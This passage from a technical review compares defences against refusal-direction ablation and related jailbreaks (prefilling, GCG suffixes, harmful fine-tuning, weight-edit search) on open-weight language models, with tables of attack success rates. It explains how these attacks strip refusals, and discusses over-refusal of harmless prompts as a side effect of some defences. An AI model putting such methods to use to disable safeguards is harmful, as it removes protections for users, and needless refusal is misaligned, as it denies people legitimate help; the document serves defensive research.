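In the two right-hand columns, where the same direction is applied to all three models, the LAT model has the highest refusal rate. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most damaging to every model. This resolves much of the paradox, because LAT made the model slightly harder to disable with any given direction but made the best direction easier to find. The 38.1% for embedding-space training mostly reflects a poor estimate of the direction, since the LAT model's direction cut the embedding-space model's refusals to 13.7%. Under the most damaging direction in the table, the LAT model's refusal rate is 6 percentage points higher than the original model's, which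 is more than chance would explain, and 3 points higher than the embedding-space model's, which could be due to chance.

The experiment covers one model from 2023, one perturbed layer and the untargeted form of LAT. The original model had no extra training, so some of the differences may come from the additional data rather than the perturbations. The team also ablated only one direction at a time. The second component is four times as large in the LAT model as in the others, so removing two directions might be particularly effective against that model.

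### Removing the refusal direction during training

A developer who wants refusals to survive ablation can apply ablation during training instead of searching for a δ. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call their version of this ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They also wanted to protect models against jailbreak prompts, and argued that removing the refusal direction can substitute for the worst perturbation and takes less compute than finding it.

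On Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, successful jailbreaks of four types moved the activations of harmful prompts roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts stopped most of the jailbreaks from working. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) later added a control. A jailbreak that scrambles word order succeeded on 82% of requests to a refusal-trained Gemma 2 9B. Restoring the refusal direction lowered the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

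The other evidence is weaker. Yu and colleagues compared a perturbation along the refusal direction with 99 random perturbations of the same length and ranked them by how far each shifted the model from refusing to complying. Directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But in 4,096 dimensions, even the best aligned of 99 random vectors will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with a given direction, so almost any direction that matters for refusal would rank above them. Showing that ablation approximates the worst case would require comparing it with a perturbation found by gradient search.

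ReFAT trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. On half of the harmful examples, chosen at random, it subtracts the difference of means d from the activations:

h' = h − d

This moves the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one, as ablation did in the two-dimensional example, and the model still has to produce the refusal. The direction d changes as the weights change during training, so the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. That takes a few extra forward passes. LAT and embedding-space training need about ten times as much computation, because they search for a new perturbation at each step.

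The table gives the attack success rate under ablation, as an average over three judges:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training only | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Embedding-space training | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |
| ReFAT, no ablation | 7.6% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

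The refusal-training baseline used the same data as ReFAT but no perturbation, a control that the study of extended refusals lacked. The extra refusal examples helped Gemma a good deal and Llama hardly at all, and the rest of ReFAT's improvement came from the perturbation. With ReFAT, ablation raised the attack success rate on Llama only about 3 points above the rate without an attack, compared with 14 or 15 points on the other two models. The LAT figure is for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which was trained on different data.

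ReFAT did little to make the models refuse harmless prompts more often. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, Llama answered 97.6% after training (97.2% before), Gemma 88.7% (89.2%) and Mistral 88.4% (92.4%). The training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest, which made the test easier for these models. Some GCG suffixes still worked by pushing the model into Italian or slang, and the team suspects that a direction computed from standard English instructions doesn't carry over well to such text.

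These results need independent confirmation. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

### Ablation at random layers and tokens

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which differs from ReFAT in three ways. It computes one direction from the original model and uses it throughout training. It removes that direction only at randomly chosen places. It also adds training examples in which a refusal follows the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, an idea from Qi and colleagues.

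For each layer, the method draws a random number Q that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and for each token t at that layer another one, M, with the same probability. The activation becomes

h' = h − Q·M·r(r·h)

so a given token loses its refusal component at a given layer with probability p². At the recommended p = 0.5, that is a quarter of the time. The model therefore sees the signal vanish at unpredictable points and has to recover from each of them.

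After training, Xie and colleagues ablated either the original model's direction (the "old" one) or a direction computed afresh from the trained model (the "new" one). The figures are attack success rates:

| Model | Original model | Refusal training, new direction | DeepRefusal, old direction | DeepRefusal, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
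| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The only ablation result reported for Mistral 7B uses a refusal direction computed before DeepRefusal training. Ablating it after training succeeded on none of the requests. This is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because ordinary refusal training can also make an old direction ineffective. In Llama 2, ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of ablating the old direction to 20.7%, but ablating a newly computed one still succeeded on 73.3% of requests.

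Llama 3 trained without the harmful prefixes resisted ablation completely, but prefilling succeeded on 83.7% of requests. Trained with the prefixes but without ablation, it resisted prefilling (3.0% success) but lost most of its refusals to ablation (77.7%). Earlier work by Qi and colleagues had left open whether teaching a model to refuse later in its answer also protects against ablation. These results suggest that it gives little protection, so the two weaknesses seem to need separate remedies.

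Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but they found the recomputed directions unstable, and ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests. A version with a separate direction for each layer, another feature of ReFAT, did about as badly, with ablation succeeding on 77.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with ReFAT's own results on the same Llama model. The two methods also differ in how much they remove and where, so the failures don't refute ReFAT, but they make repeating ReFAT's original experiment more urgent.

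DeepRefusal had costs. On Llama 3, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4% and the score for conversation quality on MT-Bench from 6.89 to 5.94, although plain refusal training accounts for much of both drops. The probability p also had to be high enough to protect refusals and low enough to keep the model useful:

| p | Attack success, old direction | Attack success, new direction | Harmless prompts refused |
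|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The over-refusal test used 200 prompts, so each rate has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. The rise from 20.0% to 28.5% is therefore uncertain, but the rise to 49.5% is well outside that margin.

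### What the models learn

A model that refuses after ablation may have learned a second way to refuse that doesn't depend on the ablated direction. It may also have moved its refusal signal to a new direction, which the next attacker can find, or have become so cautious that it refuses with little or no signal.

At p = 0.3, DeepRefusal seems to have moved the refusal direction. After training, ablating the old direction hardly bypassed refusals any more, but ablating a newly computed one worked nearly as well as ablation had before training. The same seems to have happened to some extent in Llama 2 at p = 0.5, where ablating the old direction did nothing and ablating the new one succeeded on 36.9% of requests. Tests that use only the direction from before training would miss this.

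The two-dimensional example shows that refusals can become harder to ablate just because the model refuses more prompts of every kind. After the training step, ablating r still moves the average harmful activation to (4, −3), which is also the average harmless activation. Training raises the probability of refusal at that point from 8% to 29%, for the ablated harmful prompt and the harmless prompt alike. Real models have other dimensions that can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the question is whether training makes the models use them.

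Coalson and Hong's measurements suggest that caution explains a good part of the robustness in some models. They tested several defences on Llama 3 8B, with either the difference of means or a direction found by gradient search. The table sets their attack success rates beside those of the two earlier studies and adds the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that each model in their study answered:

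| Training | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong, difference of means | Coalson and Hong, searched direction | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| LAT | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| Embedding-space | 36.5% | not tested | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Refusals after harmful prefixes | not tested | 77.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
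| DeepRefusal | not tested | 0.2% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |

When models were trained to refuse even after a harmful prefix, attacks using ablation succeeded 77.7% of the time in one study and 2.0% in another. Differences in judges, prompts and the choice of direction must explain some of this gap. But the model that resisted ablation also answered only 26% of XSTest prompts, compared with 80% of a similar set for the other model. Embedding-space training shows the same pattern. Yu and colleagues' version, trained on ReFAT's data, answered 96.6% of XSTest prompts and lost many refusals to ablation, while Coalson and Hong's version answered 18% and lost few.

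The evidence of a second route to refusal is better in models that Coalson and Hong trained to have one. Their method finds a refusal direction by gradient search, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It does this for ten rounds, and each round also removes all the earlier directions. In Llama 3 trained this way, ablating all ten directions together raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When each round of training removed only the newest direction, the same test raised it to 97%. That second model had also learned several directions that could trigger refusal when added, but none served as a backup, much like the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in ordinary chat models.

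The first of these models answered 92% of the XSTest prompts, so general caution is not the obvious explanation for its robustness. However, its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which most of its competitors' data probably didn't. Its protection was also incomplete. An attacker would search the finished model for new directions instead of reusing the ten from training, and one such search produced a direction whose ablation succeeded on 17% of requests. Coalson and Hong removed only one newly found direction at a time. Prefilling succeeded on more than 83% of requests, about as often as on the version of DeepRefusal without harmful prefixes, so whatever second route the model had learned did not help once a harmful answer had begun.

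Brugere and colleagues, who retrained LAT and ReFAT on eight models, argue that this robustness remains specific to the direction used in training, because harmful and harmless activations are still easy to separate and an attacker can estimate another direction from them. Yu, Xie, Coalson and their colleagues all measured over-refusal in undisturbed models. Counting refusals of harmless prompts after ablation would help show how much of the remaining robustness is overcaution. A model with a real second route to refusal should still refuse harmful prompts after ablation while answering harmless ones, whereas an overcautious model would refuse many of both.

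## Circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training

Latent adversarial training and similar methods teach a model to refuse even while its activations are disturbed. Circuit breakers instead target the harmful answer, so that a model that fails to refuse still can't complete it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to counter harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains a downloaded model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Neither circuit breakers nor tamper-resistant training is built around the refusal direction, so ablating that direction is a good test of how far their protection extends.

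### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves the activations behind harmful output intact, so a model can reach them again once an attack gets past the refusal. Their method, representation rerouting, uses a set of harmful answers and a "retain set" of ordinary conversations. For models that already refuse, they removed the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because a request could trigger refusal and training would then act on the wrong activations. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

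Let h₀(x) be the activation of the frozen original model on a text x, and h(x) the activation of the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity of the two, cut off at zero:

L_break = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x)))

On the retain set, it is the distance between them:

L_retain = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖

If the original activation on a harmful answer is (4, 3), a new activation of (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. A new activation of (−3, 4) is perpendicular to the original, so the similarity is 0 and the loss no longer drives the activation further away. On harmless text, any change in the activation increases the loss. For example, a shift from (2, 1) to (2, 2) adds 1.

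The weights of the two losses change over the T steps of training. At step t, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) · L_break + α(t/2T) · L_retain

For Llama 3 8B, the team used α = 10 and 150 steps. The weight on disrupting harmful text therefore falls from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on keeping everything else unchanged rises from 0 to 2.5 to 5.

These losses do not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, and it often produces gibberish. A low attack success rate in the results below may therefore reflect broken-off answers rather than refusals. Xie and colleagues consider the gibberish a serious drawback because users should get a clear refusal.

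If someone ablates the refusal direction in a model trained with circuit breakers, the model may start a harmful answer, but the harmful text should trigger the altered activations and make the answer incoherent. This works only if the model can still detect harmful text after the ablation. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so this detection may survive. But if the circuit breaker relies on the refusal direction to detect harm, ablating that direction disables both refusal and the circuit breaker.

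### The original results and an early re-test

Zou and colleagues measured attack success with the HarmBench classifier and checked its judgements by hand:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
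| Steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

The training used none of these attacks. The models' conversation scores on MT-Bench fell by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, but Llama refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests from real users, up from 2.2% before training. The steering test is the closest to ablation, but it adds a vector at some layers and leaves the model's own refusal signal in place, so it doesn't show what happens when that signal is removed.

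The team also compared circuit breakers with classifiers that monitor the model's activations and stop it when they detect harm. At similar over-refusal rates, an average of 6.8% of attacks on Llama succeeded with the better classifier, compared with 3.1% with circuit breakers. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the classifier.

Circuit breakers protected best against the kinds of harm in their training set. When the team trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model resisted requests in its own category well, and its resistance to other categories depended on how similar they were to the training data. A circuit breaker may therefore miss harmful answers on unfamiliar subjects, whether or not anyone has edited the model.

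Within weeks, Schwinn (2024) published the first challenge, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. A few simple changes to the attack that optimises input embeddings raised its success rate from about 10% to 100%. The original rate had evidently reflected a weak attack as well as a strong defence, though Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks.

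### Circuit breakers under ablation

Xie and colleagues gave circuit breakers the same two ablation tests as DeepRefusal, using the refusal direction from before the training (old) or after it (new). Attack success rates were:

| Model | Undefended | Circuit breakers, old direction | Circuit breakers, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 7.9% | 66.0% |
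| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 27.8% | 39.5% |

On Llama 3, the new direction hardly worked, but the old one disabled the defence on nearly half of the requests. The 1.2% therefore mostly reflects a poor estimate of the direction, much like the apparent robustness of embedding-space training in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. In Llama 2, refusal seems to have moved to a different direction, because the old direction no longer worked and the new one did. With the more damaging direction for each model, attacks succeeded between 39.5% and 66.0% of the time. Circuit breakers helped in all three models, though much less than the original results had suggested.

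Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 75.4% to 42.8%, and they attribute the drop to nonsensical output. The 42.8% figure is doubtful because their arithmetic and general-knowledge scores for Llama 3 with circuit breakers match those for Mistral with circuit breakers to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Zou and colleagues found almost no change in Llama's arithmetic score (78.6% before and 78.5% after).

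Muhamed and colleagues tested a wider range of models. The table gives attack success on harmful requests sent directly and after ablation of a newly computed direction:

| Model | Direct, undefended | Direct, circuit breakers | Ablated, undefended | Ablated, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 11.3% | 85.1% | 1.1% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 27.0% | 50.3% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 26.1% | 8.5% | 87.0% | 6.5% |
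| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 1.3% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5% | 10.7% | 90.7% | 77.6% |

Protection ranged from nearly complete to nearly absent. On Gemma 2 and Qwen3, the training also left conversation scores and responses to direct requests almost unchanged, so it may have barely changed these models. The team tried only three to five configurations per defence on each model other than Llama, and a longer search might have found better ones.

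The results for Yi and Llama are also odd because both models gave harmful answers less often after ablation than before it. Surviving refusals can't explain the drop, since removing a refusal signal shouldn't create new refusals. More likely, the ablation disturbed the activations enough to make answers to harmful requests incoherent. The team checked that outputs were coherent, but only on ten harmless prompts. The 11.3% for Llama also conflicts with the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues measured and the 0.4% in Xie and colleagues' test, so differences between judges may partly explain these results.

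When Muhamed and colleagues repeatedly removed new directions from Llama 3, attack success against circuit breakers reached 75% at worst, compared with 58% for the best defence, while the conversation score fell from 7.7 to 5.9. In work that Brugere and colleagues cite, circuit breakers also withstood a single-direction edit but failed against edits to several directions.

### Tamper-resistant training and self-destructing models

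To protect refusals from harmful fine-tuning, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attack inside the training loop. Their method, TAR, copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and changes the original weights so that the next copy will end up safer. In symbols, it solves

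min over θ of λ₁ · average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over several simulated attacks. For refusal, L_safe is the preference loss from direct preference optimization, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the harmful text as the rejected one. L_retain combines the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations there. The structure resembles latent adversarial training, with a fine-tuning run in place of the perturbation δ.

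TAR approximates the simulated attack as a fixed shift of the weights, attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to θ, which avoids tracing how the attacked weights depend on θ through every step of the simulated run.

The choice of L_safe matters a great deal. The team first applied TAR to a related problem, keeping a model from relearning hazardous knowledge. When they trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell back, so the attacker could succeed by continuing to train. When they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

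TAR was much more successful with knowledge than with refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, an undefended Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of biosecurity questions correctly and the TAR version 35.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Protection varied with the kind of fine-tuning and was weaker for some kinds unlike those in training. The results for refusal, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, were:

| Llama 3 8B | Attack success after fine-tuning | MT-Bench before fine-tuning |
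|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 63.9% | 6.3 |

TAR lowered attack success by a modest 8.6 points, but it also lowered the conversation score by 1.8 points, which is a large drop. The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR instead of 63.9%, which hardly changes the comparison.

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), lets harmful fine-tuning proceed but makes it ruin the model. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_ok the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise

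cos(g_harm, g_ok)

so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step of size η against g_harm changes the loss on harmless text by about −η(g_harm · g_ok). Suppose g_harm is (3, 4) and η is 0.01. If g_ok is (4, 3), the step lowers the loss on harmless text by 0.24, so harmful fine-tuning improves the model's ordinary answers too. If SEAM has turned g_ok into (−4, −3), the same step raises that loss by 0.24, and repeated steps should wreck the model. Further terms make harmful text less likely and train the model on refusals. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might find a way to optimise for harmful tasks while protecting the model's abilities.

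### Fine-tuning defences under ablation

An attacker who ablates a direction takes no gradient steps on harmful text, so SEAM's trap never closes. Kuo and colleagues point out that defences like these assume a model has to learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, when it often acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM or TAR and applied the best-of-many edit from their comparison of model sizes. Attack success before and after the edit was:

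| Benchmark | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% (or 68%) |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% (or 77%) |

SEAM made the unedited model safer but gave little protection against ablation. TAR did better on every benchmark, but how much better is unclear because the paper gives two figures for TAR on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The figures in brackets come from a second table, which is supposed to report the same full search. On HarmBench, the higher figure is more plausible, because the second table also shows ten random attempts succeeding on 59% of requests, which would be impossible if the full search had reached only 33%. With TAR, the unedited model also answered more HarmBench requests than it did without any defence.

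The BeaverTails figures match in the two tables. But in the paper's other test on that benchmark, which used a different judge and prompts, attack success after the edit was 98% for SEAM, 83% for TAR and 99% with no defence. TAR therefore lowered attack success by 16 points in this test, compared with 59 points in the first.

TAR may also appear robust partly because it damaged the model's general abilities. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. Since guessing gives 25%, TAR lost almost half of the model's advantage over chance. Ablation also made the TAR model's answers to ordinary instructions less similar to reference answers, but made the other two models' answers more similar.

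Kuo and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation, that TAR may keep more information about harm outside the ablated direction. In plots of the activations after ablation, harmful and harmless prompts looked further apart in TAR than in SEAM or the undefended model. This is a visual impression, not a measurement.

The results also varied between model families. Among models of one to two billion parameters trained with TAR, ablation succeeded on 16% of requests to Llama, 26% to Qwen and 76% to Gemma. For the small Qwen trained with SEAM, ablation alone succeeded on only 16% of requests, but this rose to 63% when the attack also supplied the opening words of the answer.

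### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that does include ablation in training. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) computes a refusal direction at each layer, tries deleting each one, and keeps the edit that makes harmful text most likely. If C is the loss of the edited model on harmful text, ART minimises

−log(C + ε)

where ε is a small constant, so training raises C. The gradient of this expression is −1/(C + ε) times the gradient of C, which means the push weakens as harmful text becomes less likely. Without the logarithm, training could go on raising C indefinitely and wreck the model. As in TAR, the method computes the gradient at the edited weights and applies it to the originals. A second term keeps the unedited model's loss on safe text low.

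ReFAT and DeepRefusal also ablate during training, but they train the ablated model to refuse. ART only trains the ablated model not to produce harmful text, so, like circuit breakers, it doesn't specify what the model will write instead.

The team tested ART on Gemma 3 1B, both alone and on top of the other two defences. Arrows show the change when ART is added:

| Existing defence | Attack success, ablation | Attack success, ablation and prefilling | Harmless requests refused |
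|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% | 0% → 11% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5% |

The paper summarises the gain from ART as 10 to 20 points, which is roughly the gain from adding it to SEAM or TAR. Used alone, ART lowered attack success by 44 points on Gemma and 34 on Llama 3.1 8B, but about half of the harmful requests to Gemma and two-thirds of those to Llama still succeeded after ablation.

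The main drawback was over-refusal, which rose from 0% to 11% in the model with no other defence. Similarity to reference answers fell slightly in that model and rose in the other two. Over-refusal could be higher than measured, because the team counted refusals with a phrase list, which can miss refusals worded differently. Brugere and colleagues, who retrained ART and circuit breakers on eight models, quote an ART model that responded to a harmless question about blog headlines by claiming not to understand it. The experiment lacked a control with the same extra training but without ablation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from ablation.

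### Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's robustness to one disturbance predicts its robustness to others, which would let developers test against one and infer the rest. The study used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight methods, including circuit breakers and TAR, had suppressed the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The team subjected each model to 11 attacks, five through the prompt and six through the activations or weights, and recorded how much of the knowledge came back.

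It then used principal component analysis to find how many independent patterns the resulting 65 × 11 table contained. The top three components accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with the 27% (3/11) expected if the attacks were unrelated and varied equally. Attacks that worked on similar principles tended to succeed on the same models, so robustness to one attack carries over to similar ones to some extent. However, the first component mainly separated the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning from the other attacks. The paper did not put the attacks on a common scale, and fine-tuning had some of the largest effects, which probably gave it extra weight.

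Circuit breakers lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, with the least damage to other abilities. Prompt attacks raised it by only 2 points, but the most effective tampering attack raised it to 66%. With TAR, worst-case accuracy was only 36%, but the model's conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore consider TAR's robustness unremarkable.

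These results concern knowledge, and none of the 11 attacks ablated a refusal direction. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine models with different refusal training, and all were vulnerable to tampering. With so few models, they found no clear correlation between resistance to tampering and resistance to harmful prompts.

Kuo and colleagues' second test is more direct because it applied both harmful fine-tuning and ablation to the same defences on Llama 3.1 8B. RepNoise, one of the added defences, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise.

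| Defence | Attack success, fine-tuning | Attack success, ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

In the first five rows, the two rates tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.78. Including the row for ART alone reduces the correlation to 0.18, because ART gave the best protection against ablation of any single defence and none against fine-tuning. Similarly, in the tests on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers kept attack success low after ablation of a newly computed direction but did worse than no defence after harmful fine-tuning. Combining TAR with ART gave some protection against both, which suggests that developers have to train for each disturbance separately.

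Even two forms of ablation can give opposite verdicts. Muhamed and colleagues compared the ablation of one direction in Llama 3 8B's activations with an automated search for weight edits that delete directions. RepBend is another method that reshapes activations during training:

| Training | One direction ablated | Most damaging weight edit found | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
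| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |

In the first test, the four defences are within 6 points of each other. In the second, LAT and ReFAT are nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model. The second test is harder by design, because the team reported the most successful of the search's 200 attempts, but the search barely affected RepBend. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend resists weight edits because gradient-based training spreads refusal over many parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since LAT and ReFAT also use gradient-based training.

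## Defences tested side by side on eight open models

Most comparisons so far covered a few models and one or two kinds of attack, and their results often depended on which models and attacks they used. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier tests and found that no defence against ablation had been tested against more than one ablation attack, compared with more than four other defences, or tried on more than five models. In November 2026 they published a much larger test, in which they trained each of eight chat models separately with seven defences and ran the same five attacks on every resulting model.

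The models come from six families and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Of the defences tested, LAT and ReFAT train a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed, circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, and ART trains against an ablated copy of the model. Booster, which comes from research on harmful fine-tuning, is meant to weaken the effect of each harmful training step. AMRA disguises the refusal direction. INSEP, the team's own method, makes harmful and harmless activations overlap along that direction.

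Four of the attacks edit the weights: ablation of the difference of means, an affine version of it, removal of several local directions together, and an automated search for the best edit. The fifth is prefilling. The team trained each defence three times on each model with different random seeds. For the first three attacks, it also estimated the directions from three different samples of prompts. These attacks give 27 measurements of harm per defence and model, and the search and prefilling add three each, for a total of 33. Most earlier studies trained each defence only once, so they could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from chance.

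### The composite score

The team combined harm, behaviour and knowledge in one number:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the undefended model)

Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, averaged over the five attacks. The middle factor is the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so a model can't make up for writing gibberish by rarely refusing harmless requests.

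On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, an average of 0.0754. Its weakest behavioural measure was over-refusal. It refused 6.4% of harmless requests, which gives 0.936. Its MMLU score was 78.3%, slightly above the undefended model's 78.2%, so the last factor is 1. The composite is therefore

(1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.865

The undefended Qwen had an average harm of 0.504 and behaved almost perfectly otherwise, which gave it a composite score of 0.470. Undefended models across the test also averaged about 0.47, so a defence that scores 0.5 has achieved very little.

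The knowledge factor penalises lost knowledge only lightly. A model whose MMLU score fell from 47% to 25%, the level of guessing, would have lost all the knowledge the test can measure but would still have a factor of 0.53. Averaging harm over attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the team also calculated the composite with the harm from each model's most damaging attack.

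| Defence | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

(AMRA's figures cover seven models, because the method doesn't fit the way Phi-4 stores its attention weights.)

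INSEP leads by a wide margin on every measure, but the order below it is much less certain. For example, circuit breakers have a slightly higher average than ART, but ART scored higher on five of the eight models. LAT drops furthest when the attacker can choose the attack. It would have ranked first in a study that used only affine ablation, where it allowed almost no harm (0.043). It also allowed almost none under prefilling (0.003), but it allowed 0.436 under plain ablation and 0.506 under the automated search.

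### Rankings on each model

The average composites for the individual models, with the best and worst of INSEP's rivals, were:

| Model | Undefended | INSEP | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.376 | 0.833 | Circuit breakers, 0.766 | LAT, 0.087 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.512 | 0.837 | LAT, 0.620 | AMRA, 0.369 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.850 | Booster, 0.699 | AMRA, 0.083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.251 | 0.629 | ART, 0.614 | Booster, 0.039 |
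| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.470 | 0.865 | ART, 0.607 | ReFAT, 0.292 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.527 | 0.814 | LAT, 0.710 | AMRA, 0.230 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.618 | 0.734 | Circuit breakers, 0.669 | ReFAT, 0.293 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.339 | 0.831 | AMRA, 0.567 | Circuit breakers, 0.326 |

Five defences came second to INSEP on at least one model, and four of those five came last on another. On every model, at least one rival scored below the undefended model. Every defence except INSEP did so on at least two models, and ReFAT did so on five. A developer who chose one of these rivals because it worked well on another model could easily make their own model worse.

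Circuit breakers at their default settings hardly changed the harm under plain ablation for some models. It went from 0.801 to 0.797 on Qwen2.5, from 0.647 to 0.651 on Qwen3 and from 0.121 to 0.123 on Gemma 2. Muhamed and colleagues also found that circuit breakers gave little protection to their Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models.

A weak attack can make even an undefended model look robust. Plain ablation caused little harm on the undefended Gemma 2 2B (0.121) or on Phi-4 (0.097), but the automated search reached 0.847 and 0.840. Plain ablation may be weak on Gemma partly because a normalisation step lets some of the refusal signal back into the stream. On these two models, a defence has very little room to show an improvement against plain ablation.

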